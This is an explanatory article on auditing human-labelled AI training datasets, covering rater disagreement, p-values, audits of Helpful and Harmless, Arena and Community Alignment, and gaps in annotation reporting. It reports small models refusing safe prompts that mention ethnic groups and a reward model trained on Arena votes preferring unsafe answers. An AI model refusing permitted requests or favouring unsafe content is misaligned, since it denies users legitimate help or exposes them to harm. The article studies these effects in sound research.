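# Auditing annotated datasets by content and annotator demographics

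## What does an audit of an annotated dataset examine?

An annotated dataset is a collection of items that people have judged. An item might be an online comment, a conversation with a chatbot, or a pair of answers to the same question. Each judgment is a label, such as "safe" or "unsafe", and the person who gives it is a rater (much of the literature uses "annotator"). Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots, use these datasets to teach a model which answers to give and which to refuse, and later to score how well it does. A content audit examines which topics the items cover, which they omit, and what kind of answer the labels reward. A rater audit examines who the raters were and whether a rater group labelled the same items differently from everyone else. A rater group is a set of raters who share a recorded trait, such as age band, gender, ethnicity or country.

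### From an answer to a label

Developers rarely publish how their labels were produced. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training models with human judgments, describes collecting this data as one of the most opaque parts of the process. The chipmaker NVIDIA is a partial exception, and its published procedure lets readers follow an answer through the labeling process from start to finish.

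For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took questions that people had typed into real chatbots and had two different models answer each one. Three to five raters then compared the two answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and justified their scores in a sentence or two. Suppose five raters give 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3. The procedure keeps the three scores that agree most, here 2, 2 and 1, averages them to 1.67 and rounds to 2, which means "the second answer is better". This final label doesn't show that two of the five raters preferred the first answer, one of them strongly.

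Some annotated items never make it into the final dataset. Wang and colleagues dropped an item if any rater called both answers invalid. They also dropped it if even the three closest scores lay more than two points apart, since that suggested the task was "overly subjective" or raters had missed something. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions took part, and agreement among the remaining scores was very high, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to the filtering. Such filtering is a defensible way to get a clean training signal, but it makes the dataset poorly suited to studying where raters differ.

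Aggregation is any rule that turns several labels into one. Most rules are simpler than NVIDIA's. According to *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021), the usual rule is a majority vote, though in smaller datasets an expert, often one of the researchers, sometimes settles disputed cases. A gold label is one that experts set and that everyone afterwards treats as correct.

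### Where the labels go

One use of annotated datasets is to train a safety classifier, a model that reads a conversation and flags harmful content. The main training set in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) holds 478,532 pairs of a user's prompt and a model's response, with each response labelled safe or unsafe. The classifier learns whatever definition of "unsafe" the labels follow. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports a test of existing classifiers on labels that judge the whole exchange instead of the user's request. When Llama Guard 3, a widely used classifier from Meta, was given only the requests, only about one in twenty of its warnings was right by the new definition. Further training on the new labels improved every classifier in the test. The response labels in *Aegis2.0* (2025), another safety dataset, come from a majority vote of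 three language models, so an audit of the raters behind those labels has no human groups to compare.

A second use is to train the chatbot itself. Preference data are records of which of two or more answers a rater preferred. From them developers train a reward model, which gives any answer a single number, and they then adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn higher numbers. The standard version, as Lambert sets it out, ties the numbers to the raters' choices with one formula. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), then

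P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula assigns a higher probability to the answers raters chose. Raters chose these answers because they liked them better than the alternatives, so the answers may not be correct. Models now produce much of the training data that people once wrote, but Lambert notes that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

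Labels also serve as the answer key in an evaluation. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) tests how well models judge the safety of responses. Three specialists in model safety labelled each response independently, and the majority label became the gold label. All three agreed on 97.88% of responses. They had similar professional experience and worked from the same written specification of each harm, so their agreement is good evidence that the specification was clear to them, but little evidence of how people outside the field would have labelled the responses.

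### What a majority vote discards

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to lose five kilograms in two weeks, and the chatbot responds with a plan that is close to fasting. Three of five raters label the answer safe and two label it unsafe, so the majority label is "safe". A pasta recipe that all five raters call safe gets the same label. Anyone who later trains or tests a model on the aggregated data cannot tell from the labels that the raters disagreed about the diet plan but not the recipe.

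The label also doesn't show how much it depended on the choice of raters. If one of the three raters in the majority were replaced by someone who shared the minority's view, the label would flip, even though the answer was the same. If the two dissenters were the only women among the five, and the same split recurred on every question about dieting, the label would reflect the men's view every time. With only two women and one item, nobody could tell whether gender had anything to do with the split. *#NeurIPS2023 invited talk* (2024), a report by the news site AIhub, relays the view of Lora Aroyo, a researcher on data quality, that the usual three to five ratings per item are far too few to show demographic effects. In one of the experiments Aroyo described, 123 people rated 350 chatbot conversations to create a dataset known as DICES.

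Discarding votes also affects training. Suppose raters split three to two on a pair of answers. If a reward model trains on all five votes, the best fit for that pair is a 60% probability that the majority's choice is preferred, which corresponds to a score lead of about 0.4 in the formula above. If it trains only on the majority label, the best fit is 100%, and every pass over that pair pushes the two scores further apart, so the model becomes confident about a preference that was narrow among the raters.

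Prabhakaran and colleagues measured how well each rater agreed with the majority in three datasets that still had the individual labels. They corrected for chance agreement, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In a dataset about emotions in text, 27 of the 82 raters scored below 0.3 on whether an item expressed disgust. In a dataset about positive and negative sentiment, more than 450 of 1,481 raters had similarly low agreement with the majority. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that some of these raters may have misunderstood the task or labelled carelessly, but a majority vote does not distinguish them from raters who sincerely disagreed.

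### Why each audit needs the other

An audit can find some flaws from the items alone, without information about the raters. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports that only 3,122 of its 144,721 unsafe responses contain any safe text before the harm begins. Nearly all the rest are harmful from the first word, so a classifier can do well in training by relying on the user's request and ignoring the response it is meant to judge.

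A rater audit requires people with known traits to label the same items. For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) recruited 262 people from a pool that matched the United States population by sex, age and race, and had them rate the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. For the same comment, Black raters gave scores about 0.29 points higher than White raters on average. Men's and women's scores did not differ detectably. But Pei and Jurgens had favored borderline comments when choosing the sample, because they suspected that raters' backgrounds would matter most for those. The gap might well have been smaller or larger with a different mix of comments.

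The result of a rater audit depends on the dataset's content, because a group difference can show only on topics that the dataset contains. Wang and colleagues filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and responses before any rater saw them, so no analysis of their raters, however numerous, could reveal a disagreement about safety. Sparse coverage of a topic can also hide a difference. If two groups differ by 30 percentage points on comments about religion, and such comments make up 2% of the dataset, they contribute only 0.6 points to the difference over the whole dataset, which an auditor will probably miss. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that groups' views on a specific topic can differ even when the traits that define the groups are irrelevant to most items.

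The results of a content audit also depend on who labeled the data. If an auditor reports that a fifth of the comments about religion are "unsafe," that figure is a count of labels chosen by a particular group of annotators. A different group might have labeled a tenth or a third of the same comments unsafe.

### What a p-value says

Any two groups of people will differ a little by chance, so an auditor who finds a gap between groups has to ask how easily chance could have produced it. The usual tool is the p-value, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not truly differ. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 0.05.

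In the sentiment data studied by Prabhakaran and colleagues, White raters' agreement with the majority label averaged 0.42 and Black raters' averaged 0.37, with a p-value of 0.03. If the two groups agreed with the majority equally well, a gap this wide would occur about 3 times in 100. That is some evidence of a real difference, but it does not mean there is a 97% chance that the difference is real, and the p-value does not measure the size of the difference. The difference is modest compared with the spread of individual scores within each group, which have a standard deviation of about 0.26. If those scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black rater would agree with the majority more closely than a randomly chosen White rater about 45 times in 100.

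P-values can mislead in three common ways. An auditor who tests twenty traits that make no difference should expect a p-value below 0.05 for about one of them. A large p-value, such as the ones Prabhakaran and colleagues found for gender and political affiliation, may mean only that the sample was too small to detect a difference. The standard calculation also assumes that observations are independent. The test on race implies 2,390 observations, although the dataset lists 1,481 raters; if some raters were counted more than once, the true p-value is probably higher than 0.03. Similar caution applies to Pei and Jurgens's result, because each person in their study scored 50 comments and their regression accounted for differences between comments but not between individual raters.

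### Disagreement as error and as information

For a long time researchers saw no reason to make such comparisons, because they treated disagreement as error. In a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, and that many later ones build on, every item has one true label and every rater has a personal error rate, and the statistician estimates both from the votes. When online labour markets made labels cheap, researchers asked how many amateurs it took to match an expert. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, found that it took about four, on average, to judge the emotion in news headlines. In another of their tasks, the crowd voted nine to one against a gold label that turned out to be wrong, because an expert had marked "the Egyptian president" as the head of a company. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, listed "one truth" and "disagreement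 is bad" among seven myths of annotation. Their evidence came from medical sentences, where raters disagreed on the vague ones and agreed on the clear ones, so the disagreement carried information about the item. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021) introduced the name "data perspectivism" for moving away from gold labels in order to keep people's differing views. Perspectivists publish the individual labels and, according to *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025), evaluate models against those instead of an aggregate. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that current methods still treat disagreement as noise to remove.

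On one view, much of the information in raters' disagreement concerns their place in society. People who have experienced racism or harassment notice things in a comment that others miss, so the ratings depend on who is in the rater pool, and a model that looks safe to one pool may not look safe to another. Prabhakaran and colleagues, and Pei and Jurgens, found racial differences that fit this view.

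The rival expectation is that demographics are poor predictors of individual judgments. Xu and Jurgens (2026) survey more than 110 works in *Beyond Consensus* and find that the effect of identity depends on the task. They warn against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a group's average applies to each of its members. They cite one study in which raters gave inconsistent responses about a quarter of the time, and no demographic trait could explain the inconsistency. Fleisig and colleagues point to work on hate speech in which gender, age, education and sexual orientation individually did not predict disagreement effectively. In another study, race did help, while gender and education did not, and raters' social media use and their opinions about whether toxic content is a problem were strong predictors.

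Both expectations can hold in the same data. Two groups' ratings may overlap so much that knowing a rater's ethnicity barely helps predict their next label, yet differ enough on average to change the result of a three-to-two vote. Whether these differences change enough votes to alter a verdict on a model depends on how large they are and which items they affect.

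## What does the labelled data contain, and what does it reward?

A content auditor first reads a random sample of items and works out a few categories that fit them. A dataset of 169,000 comparisons is too large to read in full, so software sorts the rest by topic. The auditor also checks the labels, above all whether the preferred answers are good or only better than a bad alternative. Some auditors then train small models on the data to see how they behave, and look up how other researchers have used the dataset.

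Chehbouni, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, did all of this for Helpful and Harmless, a preference dataset that the AI company Anthropic built in 2022. As far as they know, theirs was the first outside audit of any preference dataset.

### How Anthropic collected the data

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) made the dataset for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They wanted to know whether human preferences could turn a language model into a helpful and harmless assistant. They deliberately left "helpful" and "harmless" undefined and let the raters, most of them American crowdworkers, "interpret these concepts as they see fit". They hoped the variety of the data would make up for looser checking.

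Raters chatted with a model that offered two answers at every turn. For the helpful portion, they asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest answer. For the harmless portion, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the *more harmful* answer. The dataset records the other answer as the preferred one. Each conversation continued from the harmful answer, so it tended to get worse. Bai and colleagues chose this design to explore bad behaviour thoroughly. They warned that it was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour, and advised others to have raters pick the better answer.

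Anthropic's researchers vetted raters by the quality of their writing, not by their labels. At an early stage, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. When the researchers later labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### What the auditors found in it

The helpful portion makes up about 73% of the dataset. Its conversations are often about cooking, history or holidays, while those in the harmless portion are often about digital piracy, relationships and alcohol. "Oregano" is among the words most typical of the helpful portion, and slurs are typical of the harmless portion. Chehbouni and colleagues counted 50 terms for groups of people and found "old", "young" and "American" more often in the helpful portion, and "Muslim" and "Jewish" more often in the harmless one.

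A clustering program sorted the red-teaming prompts into ten groups, including racist language, theft, drugs, violence and privacy. The auditors called one group "irrelevant" because its prompts could hardly lead a model into harm. One rater asked whether time flows only forward, and another asked what the model would write with alphabet soup. Others wrote about bestiality and violent crime. The dataset has no severity labels, so a developer who trains or tests on it gives the question about alphabet soup the same weight as a prompt about violent crime.

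The auditors then read the preferred answers in the harmless portion. They drew up categories from 400 conversations and applied them to a random sample of 4,200. In 11.8% of the sample, the model responded well, by declining or explaining why the request was harmful. In 44.5%, it failed, for example by producing a string of symbols, repeating the question or not understanding it. In the remaining 43.7%, the answer was harmful and was preferred only because the alternative was worse.

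With a sample this large, chance could shift these shares by only a point or two. The shares depend more on how the auditors defined their categories. For example, a plain, correct reply to the question about time doesn't fit well into any of the three. Only one auditor read each conversation, a limitation the auditors acknowledge.

The shares also don't directly measure how much harm the data does. A pair with a vile answer and a slightly less vile one still trains a reward model to prefer the less vile answer. The failed answers are more troubling because, if confused answers are preferred to toxic ones in thousands of pairs, the reward model will score confused answers highly.

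 Training methods that copy the preferred answers directly will copy the harmful ones as well.

Chehbouni and colleagues trace these problems to how the dataset treats harm. Its creators left the word undefined. This produced the variety they wanted, but it also put pranks and violent crime under one label. Leaks of private data, social bias and instructions for theft need different remedies and expertise, and a single "harmless" score can't separate them. The auditors also object to treating "less harmful" as "harmless", since many raters never saw a harmless answer.

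### How models trained on the data behave

To test what a model learns from the dataset, the auditors trained three small, older models that had not had extensive safety training. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then used direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model. They trained one version of each model on only the helpful portion, one on the full dataset, and one on the full dataset without the items whose prompts contained any of the 50 identity terms.

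The test was XSTest, which includes unsafe prompts and safe prompts that only sound dangerous. A good model refuses the unsafe prompts and answers the safe ones. The table shows the share of each type that each version refused.

| Base model | Helpful portion only (safe / unsafe) | Full dataset (safe / unsafe) | Identity terms removed (safe / unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% / 0.1% | 33.7% / 61.2% | 23.2% / 49.2% |
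| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% / 1.4% | 16.0% / 44.2% | 17.2% / 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% / 1.0% | 26.0% / 62.5% | 21.4% / 59.3% |

Training on the harmless portion clearly affects how models behave. *Constitutional AI* (2022) also cites an earlier finding by Anthropic's researchers that models trained on both portions were significantly more harmless than models trained on helpfulness alone. But the small models also began to refuse safe requests, at rates that varied depending on the identity group mentioned. The auditors inserted each of the 50 identity terms into each of 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans, 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, 30% of those that used "young" and 20% of those that used "older".

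Chehbouni and colleagues suggest that the models came to associate some groups with harm because those groups appear more often in the red-teaming prompts. Removing the identity terms lowered refusals of safe prompts for two of the three models. It also lowered refusals of unsafe prompts for all three, which one might expect from removing any large batch of red-teaming data. Removing the same number of items at random, for comparison, would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations.

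The refusal rates are also rough because the auditors searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which could count an apology for not understanding as a refusal. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the answers from GPT-2 trained on the full dataset, against 0.1% after training on the helpful portion alone. That fits what the auditors had read in the preferred answers, but some of the counted refusals were probably apologies of this kind. Today's chatbots are trained on many datasets at once, so their percentages are likely to differ.

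### What other researchers made of it

By the time of the audit, other papers had cited the dataset's original paper more than 1,000 times, and developers had trained more than 200 models on the data. Chehbouni and colleagues read 100 of the citing papers, chosen by Google Scholar's relevance ranking, which may have left out older or less cited work. Fewer than half were about safety, and most used the dataset as a benchmark for training methods or cited it as background.

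Half of the papers described a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness as a necessary part of making models safe. Bai and colleagues had found that preference models trained mainly on one of these qualities did much worse than chance at judging the other. But they attributed part of the difficulty to their decision to have raters pick the more harmful answer, and the papers mostly omitted that caveat. The auditors accept that some conflict is unavoidable, since a model can't both explain how to kill someone and refuse to. Better data might, however, prevent a model from refusing an innocent question because it mentions an ethnic group.

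### Sorting a dataset by human values

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) audited the same dataset to find which human values it involves. To build a list of values, they searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy, for the phrase "human value". They labelled each paper they found with the value it mainly discussed, then merged related values under seven headings.

Five researchers then gave each of 6,501 items one of the seven headings. They had first discussed the scheme at length and tried it on 200 shared items, where their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.85 out of 1. The most common heading was Information Seeking (37% of items), followed by Wisdom and Knowledge (31%), Duty and Accountability (10%), Civility and Tolerance (8%), Empathy and Helpfulness (6%), Well-being and Peace (6%), and Justice and Human and Animal Rights (3%).

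A classifier trained on these hand labels then sorted all of Helpful and Harmless and two other datasets, OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons and Alpaca GPT-4. On test items, its F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.63 for Empathy and Helpfulness to 0.88 for Justice. People checked 500 of its decisions and found 84% correct. Wisdom and Knowledge was the largest category in all three datasets, with 34% of Helpful and Harmless, 67% of Alpaca and 78% of WebGPT. Justice made up 1.8% of Helpful and Harmless, 0.17% of Alpaca and 0.04% of WebGPT, or about eight of WebGPT's 19,578 texts.

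The high agreement shows that people can learn the scheme, but not that its seven headings are the right ones. Some of them look more like types of question than values. A request for the nearest flu vaccination counts as Information Seeking, while a question about which branch of the military is largest counts as Wisdom and Knowledge. With headings like these, a dataset full of everyday questions was bound to have few examples labelled as justice. Obi and colleagues concede that the imbalance need not make a model perform badly, though they worry about models for medicine or law enforcement.

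A bigger problem is that the method reveals almost nothing about what the labels reward. In Helpful and Harmless, Wisdom and Knowledge accounts for 33.84% of the preferred texts and 33.71% of the rejected ones, and Justice for 1.76% of both. The two versions of an item share the whole conversation up to the last answer, and the classifier reads at most 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words), so in longer conversations it probably read the same words twice. The classifier's label can also match the subject of a conversation even when the answer goes against the value it names. In one item under Civility and Tolerance, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the preferred answer goes along with the request.

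### Finding out what raters reward

To learn what raters reward, an auditor has to look at how the two answers in a pair differ. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) identify these differences without a prepared list of values or traits.

The method first uses a language model to turn each answer into an embedding, which here is a list of 1,536 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting answer B's list from answer A's removes much of what the answers share, such as their subject, and leaves a list that represents how they differ.

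A small network called a sparse autoencoder then compresses that trace into 32 numbers, called features, and reconstructs an approximation of the trace from them. Only about four of the 32 can be nonzero for a typical pair, so the network has to learn contrasts that recur across many pairs, and each feature comes to represent one such contrast. A positive value means that A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B does.

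To name each feature, a language model reads five pairs with extreme values on it and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another model judges which answer in each of 300 other pairs fits the description better. Movva and colleagues keep the description only if those judgments correlate with the feature's values more than chance would allow.

Only the last step uses the raters' choices. A regression estimates how much each feature matters once length is taken into account:

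P(the rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + βz + γℓ)))

Here z is the feature's value for the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. If β is positive, raters tended to choose the answer with more of the feature. To make β easier to interpret, the researchers convert it into a change in win rate, which is how much more or less often an answer wins when it has the feature.

The earlier steps need no labels, so a developer can run them before paying any raters. They show which preferences a dataset can measure, and the regression then shows which of those the raters expressed.

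### What raters rewarded in seven datasets

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers and anything not in English. The table shows examples from five of them, with the change in win rate in percentage points. PRISM collected conversations about values and controversial topics from a demographically varied group of people. Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote. In the Reddit data, upvotes on comments serve as preferences.

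| Dataset | Won more often | Won less often |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless | Direct advice instead of a clarifying question (+7) | Going along with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM | An informative answer instead of a refusal or a brief reply (+44) | Declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic (−14) |
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold type (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
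| Community Alignment | Concrete, practical suggestions (+36) | Prose instead of a list (−48) |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice (+31) | A brief reply with little substance (−12) |

In PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, answers that fulfilled a harmful request lost 34 points. In the Tulu 3 mixture, which developers use to train open models, answers written in coherent and fluent language gained 43 points.

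Some preferences conflict between datasets. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in Helpful and Harmless. Developers often pool several of these datasets for training, and standard methods cannot detect that their raters wanted different things.

The named features predicted raters' choices with an average score of 0.67, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a full reward model scored 0.77. The two scored nearly the same on Arena. On Helpful and Harmless, the features scored only 0.59 against the reward model's 0.79, so they miss most of what a reward model can learn from that dataset.

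The feature names may also be inaccurate. Across all 32 features, the average correlation between a feature's values and a model's reading of its name was 0.33, and only about 20 of the 32 names per dataset passed the test. Three outside researchers checked 47 names and found all of them clear and 41 helpful, but they weren't asked whether the names were accurate. Better evidence comes from Community Alignment, where some raters explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that 60% of those explanations matched at least one of the four features active for the pair, compared with 33% for four features picked at random.

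### Arena's votes against refusals

The largest effect in the Arena data was that voters penalised refusals. Movva and colleagues read the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and found that one answer rightly declined a toxic request, while the other often supplied unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. Answers that avoided sexual content also lost more often, even after the researchers excluded every pair with an explicit refusal.

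They then tested how such votes affect a model. A reward model trained on the Arena data picked the right answer in only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a standard test on which guessing would score 25%, because it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. When the researchers reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained the model again, its safety score rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other skills such as mathematics. Reversing the same labels also reorders the chatbot rankings computed from Arena votes.

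This is the study's strongest result because the researchers changed the labels and observed the effect on the model. Changing a thousand labels was enough to turn a reward model that favoured unsafe answers into one that did far better than chance. But reversing a label overrules the person who gave it. Many of the requests were for explicit or grotesque fiction, and a user who asked for a story and got an apology had an understandable reason to vote against it. The developer must decide whether a chatbot should write such stories, and the audit can only show where that decision matters.

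### Writing the preferences down as rules

An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), tries to express a whole dataset as a short list of instructions. In constitutional AI, a language model gives feedback according to written principles, and the inverse method works backwards from the feedback to the principles. A language model proposes rules that might explain the choices in individual pairs of outputs, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining rule to the data, and the rules that best reproduce the raters' choices form the final list.

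As a test, Findeis and colleagues reversed all the labels in a dataset of ordinary human preferences. A model using its own judgement agreed with the reversed labels only 27% of the time. When given a list of rules extracted from other reversed labels, it agreed 66% of the time, so the rules had captured a real pattern in the labels. A rule favouring numbered lists matched 73% of the choices it applied to in one dataset and 72% in PRISM.

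Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking each method's top ten features or rules per dataset. Theirs produced 43 significant predictors out of 50, against 28 for the older method, which did not find the Arena voters' preference for unsafe answers. They were evaluating their own method, and they note that the older one tends to find broader principles, so the two can complement each other.

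Very different lists of rules may fit the same data equally well, and Findeis and colleagues warn that someone could pick the list that fits their prejudice about a group. They extracted rules from the preferences of two groups of PRISM raters born in different regions, and the rules suggested that one group liked concise answers while the other often wanted more detail. But they had only 30 pairs for the first group and 80 for the second, and they tested the rules on the same pairs they had extracted them from.

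### Preferences that raters had no chance to express

All of these methods study raters' choices between answers that somebody else selected. If both answers in a pair are secular, a religious rater can't show a preference for a religious one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens.

The survey covered 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples that matched each country's population. Participants saw everyday requests to a chatbot and chose among four answers to each. Most of the requests concerned one of two value scales from research on world opinion. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. For each request, two answers stood at opposite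 ends of a scale, one was balanced, and one was a language model's default reply. In every country, people's choices spread widely across both scales.

The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers fell on the secular and self-expressive side, which covered only 41% of the people surveyed. Drawing four answers from one model added little variety. On average, only 15% of these sets contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained one that reflected survival values. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", the shares rose to 60% and 53%.

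To test how much this matters for training, Zhang and colleagues used a language model as the rater and had it always choose the answer closer to a given value. Fine-tuned chatbots hardly moved towards the value when the rater chose between PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, but when it chose between the more varied answers, they beat the versions from before fine-tuning in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. No human rater is as consistent as this one, and the same model also graded the results. But the rater was the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from the answers it chose between, and recruiting a more diverse group of raters would not have improved the weak result with the original answers.

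On this basis they built Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Movva and colleagues later found the effect of the new procedure in the features. Raters in both PRISM and Community Alignment were asked to start conversations about values, but the PRISM answers differed mostly in tone and in whether the model engaged at all, while the Community Alignment answers differed in substance, for example between luxury and budget travel. Raters in Helpful and Harmless also lacked choice, because when both answers were harmful they could not ask for a safe one.

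### Correlation and cause

Varied answers can also make raters' preferences harder to interpret. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed environmental sustainability won 34 points less often, probably because they changed the subject. In one pair, someone asks for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommends renting or buying second-hand for the planet's sake. The instruction to write answers with diverse values may well have introduced the sustainability advice. Indifference to the environment would be an odd explanation, since three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

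The regression shows only that a feature and a choice are correlated, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. A reward model trained on these pairs can't either, and it might give lower scores to responses that mention sustainability even when a user asks about it. An auditor therefore needs to read the pairs behind a coefficient before saying what the raters wanted. Even a misleading correlation is worth reporting, though, because a model can learn it.

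An average effect can also hide disagreement among the raters. In Community Alignment, the strongest dislike was for prose instead of lists, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters preferred prose. They also tested whether the effects of features varied with raters' recorded traits and found 17 cases where they did, five of them by country and five by political views. In one of the clearest cases, raters' responses to cultural or spiritual reflections varied with their politics. The published test gives p-values but not the size of these differences, and with so many comparisons even a small difference can produce a tiny p-value. The test also has no term for the individual rater, and the median rater contributed 67 comparisons, so a few prolific raters with unusual tastes could create an apparent difference between groups.

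## What records and how many ratings does a comparison of rater groups need?

The most important record is a rater identifier, an arbitrary code that stays the same on every item a person labels. It lets an auditor check whether a few prolific raters account for an apparent group difference. Suppose ten raters over 60 label 300 comments each. The dataset then has 3,000 labels from only ten older people. Without identifiers, a statistical test treats the labels as 3,000 separate opinions, and the p-value comes out far too small. The labels also have to be unaggregated, because a majority vote has no single rater to identify.

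Raters should report their own demographic traits, because guessing from names or locations puts some people in the wrong group. The dataset should also record how researchers recruited the raters. For *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues recruited people in India and the United States through two platforms to judge 990 chatbot conversations. Indian men from one platform disagreed with each other about twice as much as Indian men from the other. The platform with more disagreement supplied only 12 Indian raters, men and women combined, so the gap may be due to chance. But the comparison was possible only because the researchers recorded each rater's platform.

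The guidelines show what question the raters answered. If raters had to apply a written definition of hate speech, a gap between groups may mean that the groups read the definition differently. If they gave their own opinion, the gap may mean that the groups find different things hateful.

Rating times and repeat ratings by the same people help an auditor tell haste from opinion. Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues repeated their study after four months, and 19 raters took part in both rounds. Eleven of them contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. An average rater gave roughly 10,000 answers per round, so ten contradictions are few, but 3,199 are a lot. A small group that included the rater with 3,199 contradictions could look different from other groups for reasons unrelated to any shared trait.

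### How often papers supply these records

For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) searched for 34 phrases, such as "human evaluation", in the titles and abstracts of papers published from 2018 to 2025 at the main natural language processing (NLP) conferences and in one NLP journal. They then had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the full text of each candidate paper and fill in a 26-entry form for each annotation task. This produced records of 2,667 tasks from 1,603 papers.

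To check the model, the researchers filled in the same form by hand for 72 tasks in other papers and settled their disagreements by discussion. The model matched the settled answers 79.9% of the time, while two people working independently had matched each other 79.2% of the time.

The table shows the share of tasks for which the paper reported each detail.

| Detail | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
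| Source of the raters | 86.9% | 91.7% |
| Total number of raters | 49.5% | 68.4% |
| Ratings per item | 68.9% | 63.2% |
| Guidelines complete enough to reuse | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Papers reported education for 47% of the recent tasks, but the form counts education as reported whenever a paper describes its raters as experts. The figures for guidelines are also rough, since even two people agreed on that entry for only 66% of tasks. The figures for age and gender are more reliable, because the model matched the settled answers about 97% of the time.

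The form has no entry for ethnicity, rater identifiers, rating times or the release of individual labels. A paper that describes its raters as 60% women counts as reporting gender, even if nobody can tell which labels the women gave. The share of tasks that an outsider could audit by gender is therefore probably well below 8%, although some researchers may release rater traits with their data without describing them in the paper. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also expect their figures to be optimistic, because their search favoured papers that mention human annotation in the title or abstract. They don't treat a missing detail as evidence that researchers never recorded it, and an auditor may sometimes be able to get it by asking.

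Reporting has improved for most details, but not for the number of ratings per item. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Card, Henderson and colleagues found this number missing from 34% of the human evaluations they collected from a 2019 conference. In 2022 the field's conferences introduced a checklist with questions for authors about their annotation. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no substantial jump in reporting that year, and the earlier upward trend flattened afterwards.

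They found that papers on subjective topics such as hate speech, where a rater's background is most likely to matter, were no more thorough overall than other papers. Researchers who used raters to evaluate a model also reported less than those who used them to build a dataset. Readers often can't tell from a paper whose judgments support its claim that one model beats another.

### The privacy cost of releasing traits

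Kunilovskaya and colleagues reprint a passage by Haber and colleagues as an example of thorough reporting. Haber and colleagues hired 14 people, most of them Indonesian, to label attacks in online comments, and the passage gives these raters' ages, genders, languages and ethnic identities. One rater identified as Javanese, one as Minang and one as being from Flores.

These details appear as separate counts, so a reader can't tell whether the Javanese rater is a man or a woman. Comparing groups requires one row per person that links all of that person's traits to their labels. Anyone who knew that a Javanese acquaintance had worked on the project could then find that person's row and read every judgment they made about attacks on religious or ethnic groups.

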